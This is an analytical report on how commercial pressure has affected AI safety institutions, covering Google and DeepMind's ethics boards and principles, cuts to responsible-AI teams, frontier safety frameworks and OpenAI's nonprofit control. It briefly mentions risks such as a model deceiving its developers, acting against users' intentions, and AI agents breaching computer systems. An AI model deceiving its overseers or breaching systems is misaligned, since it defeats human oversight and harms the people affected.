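# Commercial pressure on AI safety institutions, and which of them survived

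## What capture, dismantling and survival mean

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Since about 2014, people who take that danger seriously have built institutions to restrain AI companies: ethics boards, a nonprofit in control of a company, in-house safety teams, written promises to pause, outside testing organisations, government institutes and laws. Many of these institutions depend on AI companies for money, staff or access to the systems they examine, and the companies compete hard with one another. Observers disagree about how this commercial pressure has affected the institutions.

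In a May 2024 column for Bloomberg, *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead*, the economist Tyler Cowen declared that the movement had died that month. His reasons, which the Irish Times printed under the title *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), were mostly political and commercial. A March 2023 petition for a six-month pause in AI development had failed. A Senate working group under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted federal money for AI research and an American lead over China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released stronger products that spring, and Cowen expected competition to bring further improvements.

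Cowen also thought the fear of AI catastrophe was losing support. Stock markets were at record highs, which one would not expect before a catastrophe, and top scientists were not publishing models of doom in *Science* or *Nature*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who had signed the pause petition, now forecast only a modest effect of AI on world output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early source of the fear, had written a more optimistic book, and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had closed, for reasons Cowen called unknown. Cowen saw the many state bills as the main remaining obstacle to AI development and guessed that federal law would eventually limit them.

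Cowen did not regret the AI safety movement's decline. He argued that people had dealt with the printing press's problems case by case rather than making it safe in advance, and that AI companies would do the same by building systems, selling them and improving them in use. He was milder on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *The death of the AI safety movement?* he wrote that public and private safety work would continue, but that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

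Very little of this concerns institutions. Cowen mentions the unusual boards of OpenAI and Anthropic but does not ask whether they still worked. Share prices reflect investors' expectations and do not show whether a safety team can delay a release. A movement can lose the public's attention while its institutions keep their powers, and the reverse can happen too.

### The movement in outline

The AI safety movement began online in the 2000s, when writers on blogs such as Overcoming Bias and LessWrong argued that a machine far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, and that getting those goals right would be very hard. Bostrom's institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) paid people to research the problem. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the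 most good, brought donors.

The idea then moved into companies. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) is a hostile account of this move, but it is specific about names and money. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, and helped to found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, citing safety. DeepMind had meanwhile formed a team to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a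 system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

AI safety institutions and the AI developers they meant to restrain shared donors, founders and staff from the beginning. That makes the later history harder to judge, because most theories of capture assume that a watchdog starts out separate from the industry.

Public attention to AI risk peaked in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The pause letter that March drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), but none of the leading companies paused. Governments held summits and founded safety institutes, and then, as the Centre puts it, "we moved on". By April 2026, a member of the AI safety movement had published an essay titled *Have we already lost?* (2026). The essay answers no, but more pessimistically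 than it would have two years earlier.

Events in September 2026 contradicted Cowen's obituary. *Ten days that changed course of AI and intensified fears* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, accounts emerged of AI agents breaching computer systems, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called for slower development. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (Hindustan Times) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were also racing to go public. A month later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, while the best-known opposing committee reported no new donations for the quarter.

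Cowen's column held up as a claim about influence for about two years. It is less clear whether the noise about AI safety in 2026 gave anyone new power over a company. Six companies signed a White House accord on safety that September, but its commitments are voluntary, and the Center for AI Safety judged in *AISN #83* that they added little to what the companies had already promised.

### What the movement built

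Technical work on AI divides roughly into alignment research, which is meant to make systems do what their designers or users intend, and capabilities research, which is meant to make them do more. The two overlap. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and this technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

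A responsible-AI team at a company checks products for bias, misuse and social harm, while an alignment team usually works on longer-term risks. Several companies have also adopted a frontier safety framework, written rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before training or release continues. These rules bind a company only as far as its management allows, so two companies changed who has final authority. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

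"Safety institution" here means any team, board, trust, written commitment, outside organisation, public body or law whose stated purpose is to limit harm from AI. Those outside the companies include government institutes, regulators, and third-party evaluators that test models or examine developers' safety practices. Critics call work or gestures "safety-washing" when they are presented as safety but do little to reduce risk.

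### Capture and goal displacement

The economic theory of regulatory capture goes back to a 1971 article by George Stigler, who argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry's benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it has been associated with him ever since. In his account, established firms welcome strict rules because such rules keep newcomers out.

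American airline regulation is a textbook case of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled which airlines could enter the market and what fares they could charge. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, cited considerable evidence that the board protected existing airlines from new entrants and let them charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they could have without it.

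Political scientists have since widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. Under Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, which appears in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when the industry's own intent and action move it "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest toward the industry's. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist called the federal office that oversaw offshore drilling a "rubber stamp" for BP. Carpenter and Moss cite this as one of several charges that may be quite plausible.

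Much confusion about AI comes from this double meaning, because two people can both warn of capture and expect opposite laws. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues observed that most commentators on AI have Stigler's version in mind, in which the leading companies want heavy regulation. Yet most of the 17 policy experts they interviewed feared that capture would produce weak rules or none.

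Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. This excludes failed lobbying, bad laws that no company sought, and good policy that industry happened to favour. They also distrust some people who allege capture, and list the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, among those whose accusations seem to serve their own business.

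The second half of the test is hard to meet. Carpenter himself, writing for ProMarket, concedes that nobody has agreed on the measurements or warning signs for identifying capture. He suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. A company's ethics board or voluntary pledge has no such statute. The nearest substitute is the founding text, such as a charter, a trust agreement or the first published version of a policy. Drift can be measured against that text. The company can often rewrite it, but the rewriting then becomes part of the evidence.

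Capture requires an outside party. Goal displacement, a term from sociology, doesn't require one; it means that an organisation comes to serve its own upkeep instead of its purpose. The classic example is the German Social Democratic Party before the First World War, which Robert Michels described in 1911. Its founders wanted to replace capitalism. As the party grew, it acquired paid officials, newspapers and funds, and its leaders became wary of any action that might put the organisation at risk.

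Capture and goal displacement are easy to confuse in AI because both can produce the same published report. Suppose an evaluator softens a report because it fears losing access to a company's next model. If the company threatened to withdraw access, that is the kind of influence capture requires. If the evaluator's managers simply wanted to keep forty people employed, goal displacement is the better description.

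### Three outcomes and four positions

A safety institution is captured when it still exists but its decisions come to serve the companies it was meant to restrain. It is dismantled when someone closes it, or when it loses the staff, money or powers it needs to do its job. It survives only if it can still do something to a company that the company would rather avoid, such as delaying a release, imposing a fine or publishing an embarrassing report that the company cannot suppress. Some cases will be mixed. For example, a board can keep its power to appoint directors while losing any practical say over products.

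One camp holds that companies have captured or dismantled the institutions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. They analysed news articles around large AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, with techniques like those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is decent evidence of attempts to influence policy, but weaker evidence of what policy would have been without them, which Wei and colleagues' test also requires.

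Cowen, among others, thinks that development has absorbed safety work. On this view, a company that closes a separate safety team may have made safety part of every engineer's job. RLHF is probably the best example in favour of this view. But absorption and dismantling can look identical on an organisation chart, and the difference is whether anyone doing safety work can still delay a product.

Landau-Taylor argues that the movement failed through its own mistakes. He says it inspired the companies it now fears by telling the world that superintelligent machines were possible and immensely powerful. He reports asking two of its leaders in 2013 whether their campaign might speed up the research. Both accepted that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects the movement to repeat the mistake with governments, which, once persuaded, will build the technology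 for their armies. He also does not see what delay would achieve, since nobody knows when such machines will arrive and he thinks American institutions are getting worse.

That last argument leaves out the reason many in the movement give for wanting time, which is to make technical progress on alignment. Research results accumulate even while governments decay. His history is harder to dismiss, but the record of donors and conferences shows only that the movement helped particular companies start. Others might have built the same systems a little later.

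The last camp sees safety rules as a tool of the leading companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the scholarly case that because the technology changes fast and regulators know less than the firms they regulate, lawmakers rely on the expertise of dominant companies, which have their own interests in the answer. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander objects that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. That is good evidence that they were sincere, but a rule can protect large firms whatever its sponsors believed.

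### Five questions for each case

These positions overlap. A badly designed institution may also have come under commercial pressure, and a rule made in good faith may also have helped an incumbent. Telling them apart requires asking the same five questions in every case.

1. What formal power did the institution have? A board that can dismiss a chief executive has something to lose. A panel that could only ever advise may have been weak from its first day, and commercial pressure cannot then explain the weakness.
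2. Who paid for it? Money from the company under scrutiny gives that company a lever, whether or not it uses it. Donors and governments have levers of their own.
3. What changed? The useful answers are dated and checkable: a clause deleted from a policy, a budget cut, a number of people who left.
4. What evidence ties the change to commercial interest, and not to politics, scandal or poor performance? Competition is always a plausible suspect. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. But the Future of Humanity Institute, which Cowen counted among the signs of the movement's death, belonged to a university, and its closure alone tells us nothing about AI companies. Internal documents, testimony and the order of events count for more than motive.
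5. What remains? Staff who move to another organisation may carry the work with them, but the power to stop a release usually stays behind, and it may lapse if nobody inherits it.

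## Google, DeepMind and the first ethics teams

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy it, which put the founders in a strong bargaining position. Google bought it in January 2014 for a price the press put between $400 million and $650 million, and accepted two unusual conditions. It would set up an ethics board (Efrati, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*) and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

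### DeepMind's search for independence

In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the ethics board, rather than Google's management, control of any AGI DeepMind built. Neither company has published the contract, and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, but the reviewer thinks he lacked the necessary political skills.

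The board's only known meeting took place in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. By the end of that year Musk had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. If *1843* described the contract correctly, the board's main power would have begun only once AGI existed. Until then the board had no obvious say over DeepMind's ordinary research, so Google could use that research as it liked without changing the contract.

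DeepMind's leaders next spent years negotiating with Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to change DeepMind's legal status. Among other ideas, they wanted a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The talks failed, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that they were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He added that an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

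DeepMind's founders had wanted a body that could veto Google's decisions, but the one they got was run by Google. DeepMind set up an ethics research unit in 2017, with Nick Bostrom as an adviser, but it was no substitute for a veto. Suleyman, the founder who had cared most about oversight, had announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy job at Google.

DeepMind's talks about independence from Alphabet probably failed because of money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. DeepMind could not easily leave an owner it relied on for so much funding, and Alphabet would have wanted the results of the research after spending so much on it. This motive was commercial, but it predated the AI race that people usually blame, since the talks collapsed about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

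Competition in AI later removed what distance remained between DeepMind and Google. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Around the same time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradual release collapsed once consumers had taken to ChatGPT.

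The merger put Hassabis in charge of all of Google's main AI research. Someone who thinks safety depends on having the right person present when decisions are made could consider that better than independence. But it depended on Hassabis staying in the job, and he stayed for a little over three years.

### Google's principles and its ethics researchers

Google's own rules on AI began with a staff protest over a military contract. In 2018 employees learned that the company was supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and in June published its AI Principles, which listed four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that break accepted principles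 of international law and human rights.

The list set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. It may also have cost Google money. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may have made less difference than Google suggested. Still, few of the voluntary commitments from these years even arguably led a company to give up revenue.

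Google's next institution was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

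The council, which could only advise, closed before it had met because of a political fight among staff and the public, not because of commercial pressure. Its closure shows how much Google's ethics arrangements depended on which groups were angry at the time. The same kind of staff protest had produced the AI Principles a year earlier.

The best-known conflict began in late 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other social harms. Gebru had co-written a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set several conditions, including that Google explain who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would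 arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment immediately.

Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the company had accepted her resignation. He also said she had submitted the paper too late for a proper review, and that it fell below Google's standard for publication because it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google separately objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Her supporters, including some 2,700 Google employees who signed a letter, believed Google was censoring research that was inconvenient to its business.

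In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of its systems after she had used a program to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired her the next month, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell considered the dismissal retaliation.

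Even if both of Google's stated reasons are true, commercial interests may also have played a part. Google was already using language models in its search engine. The company routinely reviewed papers before publication, but staff disputed that it usually enforced the deadlines it cited against Gebru. The evidence is consistent with both a company protecting a valuable technology and a personnel dispute that managers handled badly. The team lost its two leaders and much of its confidence that it could publish criticism of Google's own products. Staff numbers would not show this damage, because Google then promised to double its AI ethics staff to 200 people.

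Google gave up the 2018 pledge on 4 February 2025. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that the company's website still listed all four forbidden applications on 30 January. The new text dropped the list and promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) compared the old and new wording. The change is easy to measure because the 2018 pledge was definite enough for anyone to check whether Google was building weapons. Under the new text, Google itself judges which oversight is appropriate.

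When asked for its reasons, Google pointed to a blog post on its updated approach, which Hassabis had co-written. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the post: "We believe democracies should lead in AI development." The post described a global competition for AI leadership and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to work together, including on national security. Eleven years earlier, Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that its work would have no military use. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts.

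*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, called the new language vague and the change a broken promise. Google's argument deserves a better answer. Someone can sincerely believe in 2025 that democratic governments need good military AI without having believed it in 2014, and the war in Ukraine had changed many people's minds about defence work.

But the timing also suited Google's business. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped the promise weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence customers in the preceding months. Both politics and the prospect of contracts favoured the change, and no internal document has come out that shows how much each mattered.

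### Cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Three other companies closed or broke up responsible-AI teams within about a year, and the evidence about their motives varies a great deal.

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and about a week later laid off roughly half of its 7,500 staff, including all but one member of a team that studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated people fairly. He was cutting almost everything, so this was probably not a judgement on AI ethics in particular.

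Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and Microsoft dismissed them in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported these numbers and obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which an executive told the team that Microsoft's two most senior technology leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Among these cases, this is about the clearest link between competition and a cut. Microsoft replied that it had kept its central Office of Responsible AI. It said that spring that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time.

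Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. No headcount was reported. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible development, which fits the view that companies have absorbed safety work. The year before, Meta had disbanded a separate team of about two dozen people that examined the possible harms of new products.

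At Microsoft and Meta the argument therefore turns on what happens to people like these once they sit inside, or beside, a product group.

### Why ethics teams lack power

Researchers have interviewed many of these people, usually anonymously. In an early study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered their work. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later led the team that Musk cut at Twitter.

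*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of daily life in responsible-AI work. The researchers approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI efforts at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. One of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

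Open hostility was less of a problem for the ethics staff than having no authority to require a change and little money or time of their own. Interviewees mostly described product teams as agreeable, and several were pleasantly surprised by how willing people were to help. But they had to win people over one at a time, which is why Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs".

The ethics teams kept failing because of how the companies worked. Product managers controlled budgets and timetables, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only when the product was nearly finished, so any serious objection meant delay. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

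Companies also relied on metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics had no accepted metric. An intern at a firm whose business depended on engagement had to look for proof that slowing its product down would lose the company less money than not slowing it down, but he never saw anyone find it. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the friendships and alliances that ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

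Individuals who objected therefore did so at their own risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become the whistleblower, with no protection, if something went wrong. Many interviewees cited Gebru's case as proof of what could happen to people who objected, particularly those from marginalised groups. A director at another large company told the researchers it was so well managed that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

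Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common any of this is. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, which would make the findings too negative. But many people refused to be interviewed because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and they may have had worse experiences. The study also did not measure whether products became more or less harmful.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports similar findings from a later study with different people. The 26 interviewees, all in the United States, worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so in the previous three years. Ethics staff could get changes made when they presented a problem as a matter of regulation or product quality. A model that works badly for some customers, for example, is a worse product. Harms that fit neither argument got little attention, and the paper's term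 for the ethics that remains is "minimum viable ethics". One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had independently adopted the same tactic. She almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and told them she was there to help make a better product.

The best evidence that the work has nonetheless spread is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers often tested for unfair results only after a public scandal, or when one motivated employee took it up. From about 2023, many described established testing procedures, specialised jobs and internal audits, and some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

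Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Both findings need some caution because most of the studies rely on what practitioners told interviewers, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft. But the findings are compatible, and on this evidence absorption spreads the practices while leaving the veto with product managers.

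Ali, Christin and colleagues' policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) reports that the ethics workers interviewed for their study consistently expected regulation to make executives take the work seriously, especially if it carried fines. The brief also warns that fixed numerical thresholds for fairness could backfire, because no single measure suits every product.

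### Google DeepMind in 2026

Google DeepMind still has safety teams. Anca Dragan, a roboticist, leads its work on AI safety and alignment, which covers present products as well as the alignment of future systems and tests for dangerous capabilities. The alignment and testing group said in 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far that year. DeepMind's safety researchers also helped develop the training methods behind language models.

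The main written constraint on the company is its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. One such level is reached when a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind tests its models periodically for signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company is supposed to tighten security around it and make a documented case that release is safe. A Google corporate governance body then decides whether the case is good enough.

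Google published a second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, the same day it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The new version covered more risks, including the possibility that a model might deceive its developers. But Google also wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". There is a reasonable argument for this condition, because one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals release equally dangerous models. However, it also allows Google to do less in response to competition.

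In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual safety documentation. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later, but outside experts complained that the card contained little about the results of safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was meeting them.

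The public could use the "experimental" model from the first day, so the label does little to excuse the delay. Three weeks without a document is a minor failure compared with releasing a dangerous model, and nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The dispute did show that Google could interpret its own promise, fail to keep it as others understood it, and face no consequence beyond bad publicity.

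Competition has since become harder for Google. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left to start a company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Given the previous decade, one might have expected Google to rush out its next big model.

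On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but held back its wider release. It gave the model first to vetted cybersecurity experts through its Fairwind Program, because the model's skill at finding software flaws could also help criminals. Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon*: "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach." The company said it would use testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before wider release, but BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* noted that it gave no date for that release.

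The documentation was also far better than in 2025. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers its assessment under the framework, testing by outside organisations, and methods for monitoring the model if it acts against its users' intentions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found its contents frustrating (*Gemini 4 Argon*). He could not tell what some of the scores meant, and he found that Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He pointed out that Google could not rule out that the model had reached some of its risk thresholds.

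Google hurts its own business by keeping its best model from most paying customers while it trails its rivals, so something at the company can still restrain it. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to its safety institutions. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports the decision alongside several outside pressures. Anthropic had already restricted a comparable model. In June, the American government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two others, and had then set up a voluntary vetting process in which Google took part. Google announced its decision a day after Pichai signed the White House accord.

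The restriction also fits Ahlawat and colleagues' finding that safety staff tend to win when an ethical problem is also a legal and commercial one, as it is when a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers. A harder test would be a risk that officials were not watching and customers did not mind. Google has not said whether Dragan's team could stop a release in that case if Kavukcuoglu wanted to go ahead.

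## OpenAI's nonprofit and its control over the company

OpenAI began with no owner, unlike DeepMind, whose founders sold it to Google and then spent years asking for independence. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, no investor could outvote OpenAI's directors, who chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. The main outside check was the state attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

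### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's own board would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and close enough to AGI, and no outsider could force the board to act. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that left out the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. He has a point, since merging the two leading projects would concentrate a great deal of power. But OpenAI dropped the promise at about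 the time it might have begun to matter. By September OpenAI was predicting that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, according to the alignment researcher Christiano (2026) in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had two conflicting statements of principle on what it would do if a safer rival pulled ahead.

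To pay for computing power, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees had to agree that its duty to the Charter came before their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and about $13 billion in all by 2023, but did not get a seat on the board.

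OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later ones had lower caps. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said in 2023 that without a cap it might have an incentive to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

Under the 100-times cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her stake became worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, so the same investor would now keep the whole $3 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company's shares (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

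The two arrangements are easier to compare if we assume that this investor is the only one and that the company eventually pays out some total amount to her and the nonprofit together.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit receives under the cap | Nonprofit receives with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million | nothing | $200 million |
| $1.2 billion | $200 million | $300 million |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $750 million |
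| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.5 billion |

The nonprofit receives the same amount under both arrangements when the total is one and a third times the cap, or about $1.33 billion in this example. Below that total the nonprofit receives more with shares, and above it the nonprofit receives more with the cap, by a growing margin. For the real company, the cap in this calculation would be the combined caps of all its investors. OpenAI never published those, so outsiders cannot calculate the break-even total.

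The Foundation's shares also have value today, while the cap would have paid the nonprofit nothing until investors had made enormous profits. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the cap would have given the nonprofit most of the money in the scenario OpenAI's founders had worried about, in which AGI makes one company richer than any before it, whereas the new arrangement gives most of that money to investors and staff.

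### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board tested its power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

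On paper the board needed nobody's permission. Microsoft, which had put in most of the money, heard the news shortly before the public did.

Altman returned five days later. Microsoft had offered to hire him and Brockman, who had resigned in protest, along with any staff who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever changed his mind and signed too. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the directors. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Under the settlement, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined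 him.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models and supplied its computers, so it could have continued much of the work with any staff who left. The nonprofit's legal documents could not have prevented this.

Money was clearly part of the reason the board lost, because many employees stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. But the board also handled the dismissal badly, asking hundreds of people to accept the removal of a popular leader and refusing to tell them why. Some of them would probably have signed the letter even if they had owned no shares.

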